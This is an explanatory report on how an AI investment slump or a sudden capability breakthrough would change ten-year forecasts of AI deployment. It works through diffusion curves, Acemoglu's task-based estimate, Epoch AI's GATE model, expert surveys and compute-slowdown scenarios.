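# How an AI Investment Slump or a Sudden Breakthrough Would Change Ten-Year Forecasts of AI Deployment

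## What is being forecast, and what counts as a stall or a breakthrough?

A forecast of AI deployment estimates how widely people and organisations will use artificial intelligence (AI) at some future date. It might estimate the share of firms that use AI in 2036, or the electricity that data centres will use by then. Such forecasts usually assume that spending on AI, and the technical progress it pays for, will continue roughly as before. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this assumption explicitly in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the American policy research organisation RAND, but acknowledge that it may fail. AI has been through "winters", periods when funding and interest shrank sharply, and they list a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as possible causes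 of another.

The effect of an AI investment slump or a sudden leap in what AI can do on ten-year forecasts depends on how the terms are defined. "Deployment" can mean several quantities that behave differently, and "stall" can mean at least two different events.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of a new AI capability into three stages. The capability exists as soon as any system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Operational deployment comes when widely used products or workflows incorporate it. Societal transformation begins when its effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable.

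Suppose one forecaster predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and another predicts no major effect on the labour market until 2045. Both could be right if a laboratory built such a system in 2030, firms spent the following decade fitting it into their work, and employment statistics stayed flat until 2045. Computer scientists mostly forecast when capabilities will exist and economists mostly forecast economic change, so much of the public disagreement over dates is between people answering different questions. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, looking at the same data, often disagree even when they agree on definitions.

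The gap can appear within a single survey. In a 2023 survey of AI scientists, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation requires deployment as well as capability, which explains some of the 69-year difference but probably not all of it. Sarma and colleagues list the gap among the effects of question wording.

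The time between a capability and its use also varies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the spread of coding assistants among software developers at one to four years after release. Medical systems that match doctors' accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training.

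Two worlds with similar AI capabilities can therefore differ greatly in deployment. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios, and technical progress slows in two of them. In Slow Burn, adoption stays limited and the economy gains little. In Open Frontier, adoption is significant, the economic gain is modest and AI displaces a considerable amount of labour. The report assigns no probabilities to the scenarios, so they show only that the Office considered both combinations coherent.

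### What deployment measures count

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked 339 experts to forecast AI use in the United States. For 2030, the median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of working hours, consume 7% of the country's electricity and provide daily companionship for 15% of adults. All three are forecasts of deployment, but none can be worked out from the other two. The common measures of deployment count different things, so different events can change them.

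| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| People who have tried AI | Everyone who has ever used it | People who gave it up, since they still count |
| Firms using AI | Firms with at least some use | Changes in how much each firm uses |
| Share of tasks or working hours | How much work AI does or assists | Whether the use is spread out or concentrated in a few occupations |
| Driverless vehicles in service | Machines on the road | Nearly all other progress in AI |
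| Data-centre capacity | Installed computing equipment or its power supply | Whether the equipment serves users or trains new models |

If a slump began in 2028, the number of people who have ever tried AI could hardly fall. The share of firms using AI might not fall either, because a company that cancels nine out of ten subscriptions is still a user, but its cut would immediately reduce the share of tasks done with AI. Data-centre capacity responds most directly to investment, though with a delay, because builders tend to finish what they have started.

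A breakthrough produces a different pattern. ChatGPT alone already had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025, and better language models could raise the share of office work that AI does without adding any new users. They might do very little for driverless cars. The experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite expect deployment of autonomous vehicles to remain limited in 2030 because of cultural resistance, infrastructure and regulators, and better software alone does not remove those obstacles.

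Electricity and data-centre capacity forecasts need to be interpreted with extra care. The 7% forecast covers power for training AI systems as well as for running them, so a developer that doubles the size of its training runs adds to the total before any customer uses the resulting model.

### Slumps and plateaus

An investment slump is a fall in AI spending, or in its growth, that lasts a year or more. A technical plateau is a period in which AI capabilities stop improving much, regardless of spending. "Stall" can mean either or both.

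Because a slump here means slower growth, spending can still rise during one. Capital expenditure by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. If it now rose by 5% a year, spending would reach a new high every year, but developers who had planned on further doublings would still be in a slump.

An investment slump and a stall in AI progress can each occur without the other. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario called Progress Stalls, in which the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. A collapse in investment is one possible cause, but the scenario also covers a stall caused by technical limits despite high investment and broad public acceptance. Conversely, a credit squeeze could hit AI companies while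 their research is going well. Capabilities might still improve for a while, because researchers also find ways to do more with the same equipment. According to figures cited in the paper, the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. It is uncertain whether that pace would continue in a slump, because some of the improvement may depend on ever larger experiments.

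Each event can also cause the other. Training runs at the scale that developers plan for 2030 need very large sums, so a slump can cause a plateau. Investors who see lower returns from each new model may in turn stop funding the next one. Slow deployment can start the same sequence without any technical trouble, since Hobbs and colleagues note that a lag in productivity gains could weaken future investment. A forecaster who sees spending and progress fall together cannot tell from that alone which fell first. The order affects how long the stall is likely to last, because cheaper credit can end a credit squeeze but can do little about a method that has reached its limits.

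Deployment continues during Progress Stalls, as people adopt existing systems and developers build applications on them and make them easier to use. The paper's historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The parallel is about capability, but it also fits use well, because air travel grew enormously in the decades after aircraft stopped getting faster.

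A plateau also needs a starting date, because the date fixes the level at which capabilities stop. Hobbs and colleagues, working from information available up to October 2025, supposed that under a plateau, AI systems in 2030 would complete four-hour software tasks slightly more than half the time. Task length here is roughly the time a human expert would need. The Government Office for Science cites a figure of twelve hours for February 2026, from the testing organisation METR. Progress could still stop, but now at a higher level than the scenario describes, which would leave firms with more to adopt.

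### Breakthroughs

A breakthrough is a capability gain far larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. One possible measure of the trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace it quadruples in fourteen months, so a fourfold gain over that period would be on trend, however startling the demonstrations, while a sixteenfold gain would count as a breakthrough.

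The record so far is hard to classify under this definition. The Government Office for Science cites METR estimates that rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Doubling every seven months would have turned 4 minutes into about 40 minutes over those 23 months. The actual gain was some eighteen times larger, which looks like a breakthrough. But it came through a long series of model releases, so it could equally be called a faster trend, with a doubling time of about three months. A future breakthrough would have to be larger still to stand out from that faster trend. Anyone who predicts how a breakthrough would affect deployment therefore has to say which trend it is measured against.

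A large jump in benchmark scores is harder to classify when it opens no new use. A benchmark is a standard set of test problems, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software. The first question is whether the system can do anything new. Scores sometimes rise because test questions leaked into the training data or because developers tuned the model to the test. Such a rise reflects no gain in capability, so it does not count as a breakthrough.

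Suppose instead that a model suddenly proves theorems that no earlier model could, but improves at little else. This is a breakthrough in mathematical capability even if few people have any use for it, because capability here means what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Hobbs and colleagues include almost this case as a variant of their *stall* scenario, in which AI systems get better at mathematics and coding but the improvement fails to generalise and the systems remain narrow tools. So a breakthrough in one capability can occur during a plateau in most others. Forecasting deployment therefore requires knowing both that a breakthrough occurred and what the system can now do that someone would pay for.

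Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 the leading systems could complete software tasks of up to about two and a half hours with a 50% success rate, but at an 80% success rate the limit was only 20 to 30 minutes. For a business that cannot tolerate frequent failures, a modest improvement in reliability may open up more uses than a major advance on the hardest problems.

### Conditional forecasts, sensitivity and robustness

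An unconditional forecast averages over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. A conditional forecast assumes that a stated scenario occurs. If F stands for the forecast in each scenario and p for the scenario's probability, then:

Unconditional forecast = (p × F for a stall) + (p × F for continuation) + (p × F for a breakthrough)

In an invented example, a forecaster expects 40% of firms to use AI in 2036 after a stall, 50% if present trends continue and 60% after a breakthrough, and gives these scenarios probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%. The unconditional forecast is the weighted average, 8 + 35 + 6, or 49%. If a stall occurs, this forecaster lowers the estimate by nine percentage points, while someone who had assumed present trends would continue lowers it by ten. This weighting works for averages and probabilities but not always for medians, which surveys usually publish.

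*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey of economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public, contains both unconditional and conditional forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, respondents were asked to base their unconditional forecasts on their current beliefs about the rate of AI progress. For the conditional ones, they were told to suppose a particular rate. Many published forecasts are harder to classify. An estimate that assumes continued investment is conditional on that investment, even if its author presents it as a plain prediction. Trend extrapolation always has this problem because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. They recommend that forecasters ask explicitly how their projections would change under different investment scenarios.

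Sensitivity is how much a forecast changes when one assumption changes. In the example above, replacing continuation with a stall lowers the forecast by ten points. Some models are far more sensitive. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model estimates when human-level AI will arrive by comparing available computing power with estimates of the brain's computation, and modest changes to its biological assumptions can shift the date by decades. A deployment forecast based on this capability forecast need not change as much.

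A forecast is robust if it changes little across the scenarios considered. A claim of robustness is incomplete without the measure, the date of the forecast, and the size and timing of the shock. In a hypothetical economy, 20% of firms use AI at the start of 2026, and the share grows by four percentage points a year up to an adoption ceiling of 50%, the share of possible users that the technology would eventually reach. Without a shock, adoption reaches the ceiling in mid-2033. If a slump halts all growth during 2028 and 2029, the forecast for the start of 2031 falls from 40% to 32%, but the forecast for 2036 stays at 50% because adoption still has time to reach the ceiling. If the halt lasts five years instead, the 2036 forecast falls to 40%. A two-year halt that begins in 2034 changes neither forecast, because adoption has already reached the ceiling. Data-centre capacity in the same economy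 would not be near a ceiling, so a two-year halt in construction would still leave it two years behind schedule in 2036 unless builders later worked faster than planned.

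## How are ten-year deployment forecasts built, and where does a shock enter?

A slump or a breakthrough changes a forecast only if it changes one of the forecast's inputs. Most ten-year forecasts of AI deployment use one or more of four methods: extending the curve of past adoption, adding up cost savings across individual tasks, simulating the whole economy, and asking experts for their judgement. The inputs to these methods differ so much that the same shock can double one forecast and barely change another.

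### Diffusion curves

Adoption of a new technology tends to start slowly, speed up, and level off as fewer non-users remain. The simplest formula for this S-shaped path is the logistic curve:

s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by year t, K is the adoption ceiling, r is the speed of growth, and t0 is the year in which adoption reaches half its ceiling. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. While adoption is far below the ceiling, it grows by a nearly constant percentage each year, doubling about every 2.8 years if r is 0.25 a year.

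A shock can delay the curve, change r or change K. On a logistic curve, the ratio of people who have adopted to people who will adopt later, s/(K − s), grows by a factor of exp(r) every year. If the ceiling K is 80%, r is 0.25 and 20% of possible users have already adopted, the ratio starts at 20 to 60, or one third. Over ten years it grows by a factor of exp(2.5), about 12.2, and adoption reaches 64%. If adoption halts for three years, leaving seven years of growth, the factor is exp(1.75), about 5.8, and adoption reaches 53%. If a breakthrough doubles r after year three, the factor is exp(0.75 + 3.5), about 70, and adoption reaches 77%.

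The same arithmetic for a technology that only one possible user in a thousand has adopted gives a very different pattern.

| Shock | Adoption after ten years, starting at 20% | Adoption after ten years, starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 1.2% |
| Adoption halts for three years | 53% | 0.6% |
| r doubles after year three | 77% | 6.5% |
| Ceiling falls at once from 80% to 50% | 45% | 1.2% |

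The halt lowers the forecast for the established technology by about a sixth and halves the forecast for the new one. The breakthrough raises the established technology's forecast by a fifth and multiplies the new one's by more than five. Early-stage technologies are therefore far more sensitive to both shocks in relative terms. The established technology changes more in percentage points, however. The halt lowers its forecast by 12 points and the new one's by less than one. A company planning depots for driverless taxis will care about the relative change, while a government estimating how much of the workforce will use AI will care about the change in points.

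On this curve, a three-year halt lowers the ten-year forecast by the same amount whether it begins in year one or year seven, because the result depends only on the number of years of growth. A breakthrough, however, loses most of its effect if it comes late. If r doubles after year eight instead of year three, the established technology reaches 70% rather than 77%.

A lower ceiling hardly affects how far a new technology spreads in its first ten years, so the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Suppose two technologies both start at 0.1% with an r of 0.25, but one has a ceiling of 80% and the other 20%. After five years they reach 0.348% and 0.345%, a gap far too small for any survey to detect. After ten years they reach about 1.20% and 1.15%, and after thirty years 55% and 18%. The annual growth rate on a logistic curve is r(1 − s/K), so when a technology reaches a tenth of its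 ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which noisy data can easily hide. The ceiling can be estimated from the data only once growth has slowed markedly, near the halfway point. Before then, a forecaster has to get K from elsewhere, such as a judgement about who could ever use the product.

The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, separates two reasons for adopting:

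ds/dt = (p + q × s/K) × (K − s)

The left-hand side is the yearly growth in adoption. The coefficient p represents adoption by people who act regardless of what others do, for instance because a salesperson called, and q represents adoption by people who act because others have adopted. When p is zero, the model reduces to a logistic curve with r equal to q.

The distinction matters in a slump because a company short of money can cut its sales staff and free trials, but existing users can keep recommending the product. With invented values of 80% for K, 0.25 for q and 0.01 for p, a product with no users reaches 26% after ten years, but only 15% if p is halved. For a product that starts at 20%, halving p lowers the ten-year figure only from 66.6% to 65.5%, because imitation already drives most of its growth.

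Both curves hold the product, the set of possible users and the ceiling fixed, and neither allows adoption to fall. The forecaster needs outside evidence to decide which parameter a real shock would change. A slump that makes firms postpone a purchase delays the curve, while one that leaves AI permanently more expensive lowers K. A better AI model might raise r by making adoption easier, or raise K by making AI useful to people who previously had no reason to want it. For the established technology in the example, a three-year delay lowers forecast adoption by 12 points, compared with 20 for the lower ceiling.

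### Task-based cost models

Economists can also build a forecast from tasks instead of users, by estimating where AI would save money and adding up the savings. The best-known forecast of this kind is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which an economy's productivity gain equals the share of tasks a technology affects times the average cost saving on those tasks.

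The first draft put the gain in total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, at no more than 0.71% over ten years, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post. That figure is the product of four numbers:

20% × 23% × 27% × 57% ≈ 0.71%

The 20% is the share of tasks, weighted by economic importance, that AI could in principle do or speed up considerably. It comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of what language models could do in 2023.

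The 23% is the share of those tasks that would be worth automating within ten years. Acemoglu took it from work by Maja Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. Vision systems have different costs from language models, so this is probably the least reliable of the four numbers.

The 27% average saving in labour costs is the midpoint of two experimental results, a 40% cut in the time people needed for writing tasks and a 14% rise in the output of customer-support staff. Both experiments studied work that suits language models well.

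The 57% is labour's share of total costs, which converts a saving on labour into a saving on the whole task.

Multiplying the first two numbers gives the deployment forecast, which is that AI will profitably do or assist 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years. Multiplying the other two gives a cost saving of 15.4%, which is used to convert deployment into productivity. Acemoglu later lowered the 0.71% productivity estimate to 0.66%. His estimate for gross domestic product (GDP) is higher, at 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, because GDP also rises when firms invest in new equipment.

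A breakthrough that doubled the share of tasks worth automating, from 23% to 46%, would double the deployment forecast to 9.2% and the productivity gain to 1.4%. If it instead doubled the saving on each task, the productivity gain would also double to 1.4%, but deployment would stay at 4.6% unless the larger saving made more tasks worth automating.

Even if firms found it worthwhile to automate every exposed task, the productivity gain would reach only 3.1%. A much larger gain would require AI to do tasks outside the original 20%, where the method becomes unreliable because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. Large changes alter wages, prices and the mix of work, so economists can no longer calculate the gain by multiplying today's shares.

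A technical plateau would hardly change the estimate, because its inputs already describe existing technology. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) say that low economic estimates consider only the capabilities of recent models, such as GPT-4, so a plateau would hardly change those forecasts either. An investment slump could change this estimate more by raising prices. If suppliers that had sold AI below cost began to charge more and the 23% fell to 15%, the share of tasks would fall from 4.6% to 3% and the productivity gain from 0.71% to 0.46%.

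An estimate that a plateau cannot lower will become outdated if progress continues. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI models performed on over 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models from mid-2024 succeeded roughly 60% of the time, and by the third quarter of 2025 the success rate was above 70%. If recent trends persist, the best models will succeed at 88 to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

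These success rates measure how often AI meets a "minimally sufficient" standard of quality, and a firm may want higher quality before it hands over a task. They also exclude physical work. Still, a forecaster who let the 20% and the 27% rise along this trend would get a higher estimate than Acemoglu's, and a plateau in the trend would then lower that estimate.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different objection to Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity: automating tasks that people do now, making workers better at the tasks they keep, doing more cheaply what machines already do, and creating new tasks and products. His calculation includes only the first two, and the essay argues that much of the growth from past technologies came from the other two.

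Acemoglu, by contrast, argues that even his own figure may be too high, because the early evidence comes from easy-to-learn tasks, while later gains would have to come from tasks where success depends on context and is hard to measure. He also told MIT that nobody yet knows where new tasks will come from. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a central estimate, but a weaker reason to leave them out when estimating how far a breakthrough would move the forecast. New products are among the main things a breakthrough might bring, and the formula has no term for them.

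The formula also gives only a ten-year total, without showing whether the gain arrives in year two or year nine. Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, adds timing in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) by combining Acemoglu's task framework with an adoption timeline based on how comparable technologies spread in the past. A slump can enter a combined model as a delay in the timeline, a smaller share of tasks worth automating, or both. The group warns that data on AI's early effects are limited and that later developments could change the projections significantly.

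### Simulations that link investment, computing and output

In the methods above, the forecaster decides how large the shock is. A simulation can instead work out some of its consequences, because it links investment to capability and capability back to investment. The most detailed public example is the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, which the research organisation Epoch AI described in *GATE* (2025). Its central loop runs as follows:

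1. Investment buys computing equipment and pays for research into better chips and better software.
2. Chips and software together determine "effective compute", the amount of calculation available after allowing for gains in software efficiency since 2025.
3. Part of the effective compute trains AI models. The larger the biggest training run, the larger the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do.
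4. The rest runs copies of those models as "digital workers", which produce output alongside people and ordinary capital.
5. Higher output pays for more investment.

The third step contains the assumption that matters most for a breakthrough. AI can do 10% of tasks until training compute passes a threshold, and then the share rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100%. By default, the threshold is near 10^30.6 effective operations and full automation requires 10^36.5, while the largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25. Between the threshold and full automation, every tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points to the share.

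GATE users can change dozens of inputs. The table lists those that bear most directly on a stall or a breakthrough.

| Input | Default (range) | Effect of a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute needed for full automation | 10^36.5 (10^33 to 10^41) operations | A breakthrough could lower it |
| "FLOP gap", the share of the distance to full automation over which AI gradually takes on tasks | 0.55 (0.4 to 0.8) | A lower value makes automation more abrupt |
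| Highest attainable software efficiency | 10,000 (50 to 100 million) times the 2025 level | A technical plateau could lower it |
| Exponent for the cost of expanding computing capacity quickly | 4 (3 to 5) | Supply bottlenecks could raise it |
| Substitution between tasks, ρ | −0.65 (−5 to −0.2) | Neither shock changes it, but it sets how far undone tasks hold back output |

The range for the training requirement is very wide. A training run of 10^33 operations automates 47% of tasks at the default setting, all tasks if the requirement is at the bottom of its range, and about 14% if it is at the top. GATE sets the requirement by the same method as Cotra's Biological Anchors model, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes, so it inherits that model's uncertainty about biology.

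Mertens and colleagues found that progress has come as a broad rise rather than as sudden jumps, which supports a wider FLOP gap over a narrow one. Their data cover only text-based work, whereas GATE's tasks include all paid work.

#### How a slump enters GATE

An investment slump is harder to put into GATE than a breakthrough, because the model calculates investment itself. It assumes a single planner who chooses spending to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time. This planner never panics or loses access to credit. A user who wants lower investment has to change the conditions the planner faces, such as by raising the discount rate, which makes future consumption count for less, or by adding a tax on hardware.

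The equations do show how computing capacity would change if spending fell for some other reason. By default, equipment wears out at 30% a year, so the physical stock would shrink by about 45% in two years if purchases stopped completely. But software efficiency initially improves by 70% a year, which more than offsets the loss. With the default values and software research still at its initial level, effective compute would keep growing for about six years and peak at roughly 2.4 times its starting level. That gain is small compared with what full automation requires, which is a training run some 60 billion times larger than the biggest one at the start.

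In GATE, cuts to research do less damage than cuts to equipment. Returns to research spending diminish so strongly that halving the software research budget slows software progress by only about 9%. This result depends on an exponent that Epoch AI derived partly from data on the chess program Stockfish, and it may not carry over to AI research that needs ever larger experiments.

Recovery from a slump would be expensive if developers tried to catch up quickly. With the default exponent of 4, expanding the computing stock twice as fast multiplies the adjustment cost by sixteen. Epoch AI chose such a steep curve because chip supply chains are hard to enlarge. A chip factory typically takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production.

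GATE also has an optional setting that models investors' fear of a plateau. The planner begins with several possible curves that relate compute to the share of tasks AI can do. The curves start out the same, but some flatten before full automation. The planner can rule out a false curve only once a training run has passed the point where that curve flattens. Until then, the possibility of a plateau discourages investment, even though the true curve has none.

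In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) gave the planner a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, and also reduced the returns that investors expect from research. Together, these changes cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. Reducing expected research returns had barely any effect by itself, so most of the cut came from the possibility that automation would plateau.

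An actual plateau is harder to represent in GATE. The true curve in this setting always leads to full automation, because Epoch AI wanted to study the transition to it. A user can set low limits on hardware and software efficiency, but the standard model treats every task as automatable once enough compute and innovation accumulate, so a stall usually just delays full automation.

#### How sensitive the results are

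Potlogea and Ho report that with the model's default settings, world output can grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating 50 to 70% of tasks. They expected the tasks still done by humans to act as bottlenecks, but growth usually still accelerated sharply even when they made these bottlenecks much stronger. When they combined lower returns to research, uncertain investors and workers who cannot move to new tasks, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

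So the direction of the result holds under many changes to the inputs, although its size and timing do not. It is less clear whether the direction would hold if the model's structure changed. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, suspects that many of its qualitative predictions might be fragile if ρ, which GATE holds constant, changed over time or differed widely between parts of the economy. He also asks how the conclusions would change if the exponential growth curves for software and hardware turned out to be the early part of logistic curves. This is the same problem as estimating an adoption ceiling from the first few years of data, except that a mistake here would cause the forecast to miss a technical plateau.

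GATE's near-term forecasts are not credible as numbers. Its default settings produce 23% growth in world output in 2027, which the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* ridiculed and which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, while the paper puts initial spending on computing at about $200 billion a year. Potlogea and Ho regard the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they accept that investors may see something that the model leaves out. Either way, GATE is of limited use for studying a slump, because a model that starts with over a hundred times the real level of spending can't show much about what happens when real spending falls by half.

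GATE is also limited as a forecast of deployment because its "automated" share is the share of tasks that AI is capable of doing. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model does not explicitly include the diffusion of technology through the economy, or the robots that physical work would require. A breakthrough in GATE therefore raises output as soon as there is enough computing power to run the digital workers, without years of procurement, retraining or regulatory approval. To get a deployment figure, a forecaster would have to add a diffusion curve, which would delay and soften the breakthrough's effect.

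In GATE's documentation, Epoch AI describes the model's results as conditional forecasts rather than its own view of the future. It warns that some extreme settings cause calculation errors, and suggests changing an input slightly to see whether a surprising result persists. In the article that announced the model, also titled *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI recommends treating the results as a qualitative description of how AI investment and growth might interact. On that reading, the most relevant lesson for a stall is that investors can cause a slump merely by thinking a plateau is likely.

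### Expert judgement and historical precedent

Survey respondents can consider factors that formulas leave out, such as politics or the mood of investors, but nobody can see which assumptions went into their answers. Two experts who both say that 40% of firms will use AI heavily in 2036 may disagree about whether a slump will come before then. Small changes in a question can also move the answers more than most shocks would.

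The clearest evidence is a 69-year gap between two median forecasts in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and in a leading journal. Some were asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 2047. Others were asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their median answer was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together.

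Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as one that requires deployment, but both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Deployment can explain the gap between the two dates only to the extent that respondents ignored this instruction, which Grace and colleagues consider possible.

The questions also differed in two other ways. Before answering about full automation, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have led them to give later dates.

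The questions also differ in that only the one about high-level machine intelligence told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The 2047 date is therefore conditional on no such disruption, while the 2116 date may already allow for wars, depressions or a long AI winter. A forecaster who pushed both dates later to allow for a stall might count the same risk twice in the 2116 date. The survey doesn't show how much of the gap between the dates is due to this difference.

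In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation were more than sixty years apart. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first of these surveys, in which 352 researchers put a 50% chance of full automation 122 years away.

The form of the question has a large effect on the answers, even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half for the probability that it would be feasible by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away among people who named years and 34 years away among those who named probabilities, a difference longer than the ten-year forecast period. Nobody knows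 which form is more accurate, so the published figure gives them equal weight.

Despite these effects, surveys can still measure a shock if their wording stays the same before and after. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and many people experienced them as a breakthrough. Between those surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only a year between 2016 and 2022. The forecast date for full automation moved up by 48 years.

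Forecasts for specific tasks changed far less. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the predicted dates moved earlier by an average of one year, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later. The respondents apparently revised their dates for distant, vaguely defined events much more than for concrete ones. A ten-year forecast of how many firms will use AI for bookkeeping is closer to a concrete event, so news that experts have moved their dates a decade earlier is weak evidence of how much that forecast should change.

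Researchers can also put a shock into the question itself, as conditional surveys do. Grace and colleagues, for example, asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much funding, half the researcher effort, or half the decline in computing costs. Hypothetical shocks are hard to reason about, even for people who know the field well. Suspiciously many respondents answered 0% or 100%, which suggested to Grace and colleagues that some had misunderstood.

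A forecaster who distrusts both formulas and surveys can look at how long comparable technologies took to spread, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks does with earlier machines and software. The forecast depends heavily on which technology is used for comparison. A comparison with electric motors gives a forecast of decades, because factories had to be rebuilt around them, while a comparison with smartphone apps gives a few years. A breakthrough would change the forecast if it changed which comparison fits, for instance by letting employees simply start using AI that their firms would otherwise have to build into their operations.

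Personal computers and the internet spread through recessions and the dot-com crash, so an average adoption time based on them already includes the effect of some slumps. A forecaster who adds a delay to that average for an ordinary slump counts it twice. Forecasters can also make the opposite error and allow too little for slumps, because they usually draw their comparisons from technologies that succeeded and leave out products that failed when they lost funding.

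## How much would lower investment slow AI capabilities?

Investment improves AI capabilities mainly by paying for compute, which developers need to train models and run experiments. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, treats growth in compute as the main driver of better AI. It projects that this growth will last until 2030 if investment keeps rising, and lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the growth might not last. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how much capability progress would slow if compute grew more slowly.

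### A model of compute and time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. Their model starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computation. F is whatever function converts effective compute, A × C, into a time horizon. Doubling A therefore has the same effect on Y as doubling C.

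The equation for dA/dt gives the speed at which research improves efficiency, and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The equation has no term for researchers, on the assumption that compute limits their progress more than labour does.

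Growth rates in the model are logarithmic, so a quantity that quadruples every year has twice the growth rate of one that doubles. The equation for Y then implies:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Growth of A depends in turn on E. As A rises, a fixed amount of experimental compute yields smaller and smaller percentage gains, so efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if E grows too. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total research compute, C + E, the result is:

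growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of (C + E)

Time horizons and compute both grew at nearly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that means γ was constant, so growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute.

Suppose compute quadruples every year while the time horizon doubles every seven months. If the growth rate of compute halves, so that compute only doubles every year, the time horizon doubles every 14 months. Progress from four-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours) would then take more than six years instead of about three.

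Because chips are getting cheaper, compute grows even when spending is flat, so compute growth can halve while spending still rises. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, estimates that the compute of the largest training systems grows 3.55-fold a year with rising budgets and would grow only 1.4-fold a year if budgets were flat. The table applies the proportional rule to those figures.

| Yearly change in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the time horizon |
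|---|---|---|
| Rises about 2.5-fold | 3.55-fold | 7 months |
| Rises 35% | 1.9-fold | 14 months |
| None | 1.4-fold | 26 months |
| Falls 29% | None | No growth in the long run |

By the essay's estimate, keeping compute growing 3.55-fold a year would raise the cost of a leading training system to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. If budgets stopped rising in 2028, matching the compute growth of 2022 to 2028 through cheaper chips alone would take another 22 years.

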